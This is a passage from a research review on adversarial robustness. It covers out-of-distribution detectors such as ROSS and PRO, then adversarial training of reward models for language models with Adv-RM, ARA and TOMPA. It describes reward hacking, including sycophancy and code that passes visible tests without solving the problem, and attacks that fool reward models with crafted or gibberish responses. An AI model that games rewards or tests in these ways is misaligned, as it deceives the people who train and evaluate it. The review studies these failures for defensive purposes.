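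On out-of-distribution images, the combined stability score did worse than confidence. Across 14 CIFAR-10 networks, its AUROC was 0.841 on house numbers and 0.844 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.890 and 0.853 for confidence. A score based on random noise alone did better than confidence on house numbers (0.910) but not on CIFAR-100 (0.846). These tests use random or fixed changes, so they don't rule out PRO's gains from following the gradient. But they suggest that stability isn't generally a better signal than confidence.

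### ROSS: the median score and its spread

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, use random noise instead of a directed search. Their method, ROSS, makes 25 noisy copies of each input and computes a base score such as GEN on every copy. It then takes two statistics: the median score $S_{\text{med}}$, and the median absolute deviation $\sigma_{\text{med}}$, which is the median distance of the 25 scores from $S_{\text{med}}$. The final score is

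$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\, S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\Bigl(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\Bigr)$$

95% of held-out familiar pictures score above the threshold $S_{95}$. Inputs above the threshold get a bonus that grows with their stability, while inputs below it keep their median score. The usual value of $\lambda$ is 0.05.

In an invented example, confidence is the base score and $S_{95}$ is 0.60. A familiar picture with a median of 0.90 and a deviation of 0.01 scores 0.60 + 0.30 × 6, or 2.40. A foreign picture with a median of 0.92 and a deviation of 0.10 scores only 0.60 + 0.32 × 1.5, or 1.08. A second foreign picture, with a median of 0.30 and almost no deviation, gets no bonus and scores 0.30, so ROSS does not raise the score when the network is consistently unsure.

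Stoica and colleagues say that out-of-distribution inputs have less stable scores, but their results support this only on CIFAR-10. Detecting these inputs by the stability of the GEN score alone gave an average AUROC of 70.5% on CIFAR-10, 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet. The last two are well below chance, so on those datasets in-distribution images usually had the less stable scores.

Most of ROSS's performance comes from taking a median. The stability bonus made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the median alone reached AUROCs of 69.9% and 84.2%, and the full formula reached 69.8% and 84.2%. On CIFAR-10, the bonus raised AUROC only from 83.7% to 84.7%, though it lowered FPR95 from 53.8% to 45.8%.

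### Raising and lowering the score

Stoica and colleagues separately tested two attacks on CIFAR-10, one that lowers the scores of in-distribution images and one that raises the scores of out-of-distribution images. The table gives average AUROC in per cent and the radius in steps on the 0–255 scale. The unattacked results for GEN and PRO come from Chen, Yeh and colleagues, who used the same benchmark and type of network.

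| Detector | No attack | Familiar lowered, radius 4 | Foreign raised, radius 4 | Familiar lowered, radius 8 | Foreign raised, radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 90.3 | 52.4 | 24.1 | 26.0 | 3.5 |
| PRO with GEN | 91.8 | 71.9 | 41.3 | 56.0 | 10.5 |
| ROSS with GEN | 84.7 | 72.0 | 71.6 | 56.9 | 54.3 |

PRO is much weaker against attacks that raise scores than against attacks that lower them. When an attacker lowers the scores of familiar pictures, PRO lowers the scores of foreign ones too, which restores some of the gap. But when an attacker has moved a foreign picture by 8 steps into a region of high confidence, PRO's search probably can't get it out, because it moves the picture by only a fraction of a step.

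GEN alone also has this asymmetry, so PRO is not the only cause. At radius 4, the two attacks differ by 28 points for GEN and 31 for PRO. PRO clearly widens the difference only at radius 8, from 23 points to 45. PRO also improves on GEN against both attacks, so it does not make a system easier to fool on CIFAR-10.

It sometimes does on CIFAR-100. With fDBD, a score based on the distance to the decision boundaries, PRO lowered AUROC from 30.4% to 28.4% when the attacker raised foreign scores at radius 4. ODIN, which raises scores, has the opposite asymmetry there: 31.4% when the attacker raises foreign scores and 27.8% when the attacker lowers familiar ones. (The text of the paper swaps these two figures, but its table supports the argument.)

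ROSS treats the two directions alike because random noise has no preferred direction. But its AUROC of 54% to 57% at radius 8 is barely better than chance. ATD, which trains its detector against such attacks, did far better at the same radius, though in one-sided tests and on different out-of-distribution images.

The attacks also targeted the base score, not the ROSS score. Stoica and colleagues did try an adaptive attack, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. They tested it at radius 4, with only five copies in the detector, and it was weaker than the standard attack, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher. They argue that averaging doesn't help at this noise level because it gives a noisier gradient. That explanation may be right, but one small test is limited evidence.

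Kalita and Singh's stability score separated pictures attacked with ordinary PGD at radius 4 from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.81. When an adaptive attack also optimized for stability, the AUROC fell to 0.09, because the attacked pictures had become more stable than the clean ones. However, the share of attacks that changed the label also fell, from 98% to 6%. An attacker who starts from an out-of-distribution picture may not face this trade-off, because that picture has no correct label to change.

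### The cost in clean detection and computation

ROSS gives up some detection on unattacked pictures, and the amount of noise determines how much. For CIFAR-10 with GEN, average AUROC was as follows, in per cent:

| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | Familiar lowered, radius 8 | Foreign raised, radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 44.8 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 54.9 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 (the usual setting) | 84.7 | 56.9 | 54.3 |
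| 0.25 | 58.8 | 55.8 | 50.5 |

At the usual setting, the loss compared with plain GEN is nearly 6 points, although Stoica and colleagues call it minimal. The loss is about 10 points on CIFAR-100, from 80.2% to 69.8%, and less than half a point on ImageNet. Halving the noise looks like a better compromise for CIFAR-10 unless strong attacks are likely.

ROSS runs the network 25 times per input. The runs are independent, so a graphics card can process them together, and the measured time on CIFAR-10 rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds per picture. The computation is still 25 times as large, which would matter more for bigger pictures or a busy system. Using five copies instead of 25 gave nearly the same AUROC under attack. PRO with five steps needs six forward passes and five gradient computations, and it can't run them in parallel because each step starts from the previous step's result.

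## Adversarial training of reward models for language models

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers then train a language model to write responses that get high numbers. This training is also a search for responses that the reward model overrates, so ordinary use exposes a reward model to something like an attack, whereas an image classifier is attacked only if someone decides to attack it.

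### From preferences to reward hacking

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the usual procedure. People compare two responses to a prompt $x$ and pick the better one. The reward model $r$ learns from these choices by treating the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Rewards of 3 and 1 correspond to a probability of 0.88, and so do rewards of 103 and 101. The training data can't distinguish the two cases, because adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

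A single reward is not a probability, so there is no accuracy to compare it with and it can't be miscalibrated in the strict sense, although the difference between two rewards can be well or badly calibrated. The error that corresponds to overconfidence is giving an unfamiliar response a higher reward than a better, ordinary one.

Developers use the rewards in two main ways. Best-of-n sampling draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model, called the policy, to increase its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Both methods produce responses unlike the ones people compared, and reward models are less reliable on these. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation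 of their accuracy on held-out comparisons was at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest reward to different responses more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

Reward hacking occurs when the policy exploits such errors, raising its reward without a matching gain in quality. For example, summarisers that Eisenstein and colleagues tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short. Averaging several reward models reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the models sometimes all made the same mistake.

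### Training a model to write bad responses

Adv-RM, which Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, introduced, trains a second language model to find a reward model's mistakes. This adversarial policy tries to write responses that the target reward model $R_1$ scores highly and another reward model $R_2$ scores low. Both are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary responses to the prompt. The adversarial policy's own reward for a response $y$ is

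$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The weight $\lambda$ was 8, 10 or 12, and the constant $C$ should make the second case worse than the first. (The paper's appendix gives $C$ as −25, but the formula needs a positive number, so 25 is presumably what they meant.)

Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0. The adversarial policy gets a reward of −16 for a good response with scores of 2 and 1.8, and 21.5 for a response with scores of 1.5 and −2. It gets −25.5 for a response that both models score negatively, at −0.5 and −3. The large weight matters because a policy that only maximised disagreement could succeed with good responses that one model scored higher than the other did. With equal weights, the success rate in one test fell from 92.9% to 16.4%. Without the threshold, it fell to zero.

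The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train the adversarial policy by reinforcement learning and collect the responses it writes along the way.
2. Keep a response only if $R_1$ scores it above the threshold and the disagreement $R_1-\lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses.
3. Pair each remaining response with an ordinary one that $R_1$ scores above average, and label the ordinary one as preferred.
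4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new model and repeat.

No person checks the new labels. Bukharin and colleagues consider this safe because the attack succeeds so often.

Like ACET and RATIO, this method searches for unfamiliar inputs with high outputs and trains the model to lower them. But it has no equivalent of their $1/K$ target. The new pairs only train the reward model to score one response below another, without specifying a margin.

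### How often the attack worked

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard benchmark. An attack counted as a success if the target preferred the adversarial response and a judge preferred the ordinary one. Success rates, in per cent, depended on the judge:

| Target | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
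| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 76 | 82 |

They summarise these results as success rates of over 80%, which slightly overstates the attack's success on the largest model. The human figures come from 50 examples per method, so the two lower ones have standard errors of 5 to 6 points. The only serious disagreement between judges is Llama 405B's 24%. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the same responses may also mislead a language model acting as judge.

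Adv-RM found crude weaknesses. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to responses without punctuation. Simply training a policy on the target's score for too long succeeded at most 24% of the time, as judged by humans. In a synthetic test, policies trained this way often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM therefore finds much worse responses than ordinary reward hacking tends to produce, which may limit how much training on them protects a reward model against ordinary hacking.

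### What retraining changed

Bukharin and colleagues retrained smaller reward models, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so their experiments don't show whether retraining would make the three leading models robust. Their graph shows the attack's success rate falling with each round, and they report that the attack no longer succeeded after two rounds.

With a retrained reward model, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional one (three times, according to the paper's summary). In a synthetic setting, where a larger reward model defined true quality, the best quality reached was only slightly higher, and the main gain was that quality didn't collapse afterwards. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a benchmark of ordinary responses wouldn't have shown most of the difference.

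The strongest competing method was RRM, which uses responses to other prompts as bad examples. Like outlier exposure, it needs no search. But training with Adv-RM was more stable, which suggests that the search helps. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs lowered performance, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another. The whole Adv-RM process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

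### When disagreement is informative

Adv-RM treats disagreement between reward models as a sign that a response is out-of-distribution, much as deep ensembles do for classifiers. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in the synthetic setting. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.70 on responses from the adversarial policy, compared with −0.05 on ordinary responses.

They conclude that extreme disagreement identifies bad responses, while small differences in disagreement mean little. This supports filtering out responses only when disagreement exceeds a high threshold. It counts against another common approach, subtracting disagreement from the reward throughout training, because this mostly adds noise while responses are still ordinary.

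The −0.70 figure is ambiguous because the paper uses the same symbol for plain disagreement and for the weighted difference $R_1-\lambda R_2$. If it refers to the weighted difference, it mainly shows that the second model's scores track quality on these responses, which is still what the filter needs but is weaker evidence about disagreement in general.

### A search without a radius

In adversarial training on images, the perturbation radius limits the search and also justifies keeping the original label, since a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Adv-RM has no such radius, so its policy can write any response, including kinds of failure that nobody would find by editing a good answer. Because these responses aren't guaranteed to be bad, Adv-RM relies on the second reward model to judge them.

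Without a radius, there is also no defined worst case to prove a limit on. One can say only that a particular policy, from a particular starting point, failed to find a bad response with a high score.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, kept the radius. One of their methods perturbs the numerical vectors that represent the words (the embeddings) within a Euclidean ball, and others make small edits to the text. They tested reward models by editing a rejected response, up to 512 times, until it outscored the preferred one. They also inserted unrelated sentences into preferred responses and counted any rise in score as a success. Attack success was as follows, in per cent:

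| Training | Typos and word edits | Gradient-guided word swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Embedding ball | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| All of these, plus typos | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

Training on an embedding ball helped least. The method takes only one gradient step, so a stronger search might do better. No method stopped the plausible word swaps, but combined training raised the average number of edits they needed from 49 to 83.

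The combined training still helped in RLHF. An AI judge preferred policies trained with the more robust reward model by 46% to 43% or 46% to 40%, depending on the penalty for drifting. The gain is modest, but it came from training on local changes alone. Tamber and colleagues also note that nobody had tested Adv-RM's reward models against standard attacks like these.

### Stopping when one attack fails

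Bukharin and colleagues stop adversarial training after two rounds because their own attack no longer works. A different search might still find high-scoring responses that the adversarial policy missed. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network, for example, withstood FGSM attacks but failed completely against PGD.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to expect this. Adv-RM's policy starts as a chatbot and writes more or less natural language. The paper's attack, TOMPA, also trains a policy by reinforcement learning, but uses a fixed table to replace each token (a word or piece of a word) the policy writes with another. The reward model scores only the scrambled text. TOMPA needs no second reward model, because any reader can see that this text is nonsense.

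TOMPA targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2. GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts received an average reward of 17.5. With a random replacement table, TOMPA's gibberish averaged 43.8, and all 800 responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. With a second kind of table, 97.6% of responses scored higher.

Random tokens scored −3.4 on average and never beat GPT-5. The reward model handles typical gibberish correctly but fails on gibberish selected by a search. The CIFAR-10 network trained with CEDA failed in the same way on noise images. Testing a reward model on random nonsense would reveal almost nothing about this weakness. Even shortened versions of the successful responses could look harmless. With the second kind of table, the first 1,792 tokens earned about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 earned over 30.

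Zhang and colleagues didn't attack a model retrained with Adv-RM, so their result doesn't show that Adv-RM fails against gibberish. They suggest adding TOMPA's examples to adversarial training, which would cover this kind of text, but the retrained model might still be vulnerable to a new attack.

### Mistakes that both reward models make

Adv-RM can't find a bad response that both reward models like, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that this problem is built into any method that relies on disagreement. Suppose that $J$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, and that any constant offset for a prompt is the same for all of them. The error of their average score and their expected disagreement are then

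$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\Bigl(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Bigr),\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

For two models with $\sigma^2=1$ and independent errors, the error variance and the disagreement are both 0.5. If the correlation between their errors rises to 0.8, the error variance rises to 0.9, but the models look more reliable because their disagreement falls to 0.1.

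More data of the same kind doesn't help. If both reward models overrate flattering responses by one point, their scores are the same as if flattering responses really were one point better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a program that checks answers.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of Adv-RM and offers an alternative, ARA. ARA trains one network to exploit a fixed reward model and another, the auditor, to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. During RLHF, the auditor reduces the reward for suspicious responses. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, where sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem.

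| Training | Sycophancy, % | Code gaming, % | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1 | 3.8 | 44.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6 | 56.9 | 79.2 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 40.6 | 66.9 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 36.4 | 72.8 |
| Reward model retrained on ARA's exploits | 43.1 | 32.3 | 70.4 |
| ARA | 36.4 | 18.4 | 78.6 |

Adv-RM reduced both kinds of hacking a good deal, but only slightly more than averaging did. Sycophantic answers are fluent and ordinary, and reward models trained on similar data probably all score them too high. Retraining on ARA's exploits did better than Adv-RM, so the choice of examples explains part of the gap.

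Beigi and colleagues attribute the rest to the auditor, because a policy can eventually get around a reward model that is retrained only once. But their auditor is also fixed during RLHF, so the same objection applies to it. They also ran all the comparisons themselves, and researchers rarely get the best results from a rival method. The most useful result may be that, as with robust image classifiers, the internal features distinguished inputs that the output did not. Among responses with high rewards, the average reward was 0.91 for genuine responses and 0.89 for exploits, while the auditor's average scores were 0.89 and 0.21.

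More varied reward models help only up to a point. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, averaging the judgements of four models from different developers made training on maths problems smoother, but after long training the reward still rose while accuracy fell.

### Confidence stated in words

Language models can also state their confidence directly, for example by adding "80%" to an answer. This number is meant as a probability, so calibration applies again. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) searched for small changes to a prompt that keep its meaning but lower the stated confidence. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on general, medical and reasoning questions.

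Swapping, replacing and removing words in the question lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions. The average fall was 17.6 points on those questions and 7.6 points over all questions. The edits also changed 42% of the answers that had been correct, although the attack was designed only to lower confidence. A second attack adds a string of optimised words to the system prompt, the instructions that come before every question. In the worst case it lowered average confidence by 29.5 points, but its average effect was 10.3 points on Llama-3-8B and only 1.6 on GPT-3.5. In smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, editing the question lowered average confidence by 4 to 7 points. All four models are now old, so these figures are a weak guide to current ones.

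Obadinma and Zhu tried to defend against the attack by paraphrasing the prompt and by using SmoothLLM, which randomly changes copies of it. Neither reduced the attack's effect much, and both changed the model's confidence on harmless prompts. SmoothLLM changed the stated confidence on 71.5% to 100% of these prompts, depending on the dataset and how the model was asked for its confidence. Two filters meant to catch suspicious prompts missed most of the successful attacks. They did not test adversarial training.

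These attacks only lower confidence, whereas the usual problem on unfamiliar inputs is confidence that is too high. In an experiment closer to that problem, they deleted words from each question, starting with the most important. The answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even when most of the question was gone. Such confidence about a few leftover words is much the same fault as a classifier's confidence about noise.

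*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) is the closest test of adversarial training for this kind of confidence. It trained small networks (probes) to estimate confidence from the hidden states of models that answer questions about pictures. The attack changed each pixel value by up to 8 steps without changing the answer, and adversarial training rewarded probes whose estimates stayed the same. The probes became more robust only by becoming less informative. In the extreme case, a probe would give every answer the same confidence, so no attack could change its estimates, but they wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.
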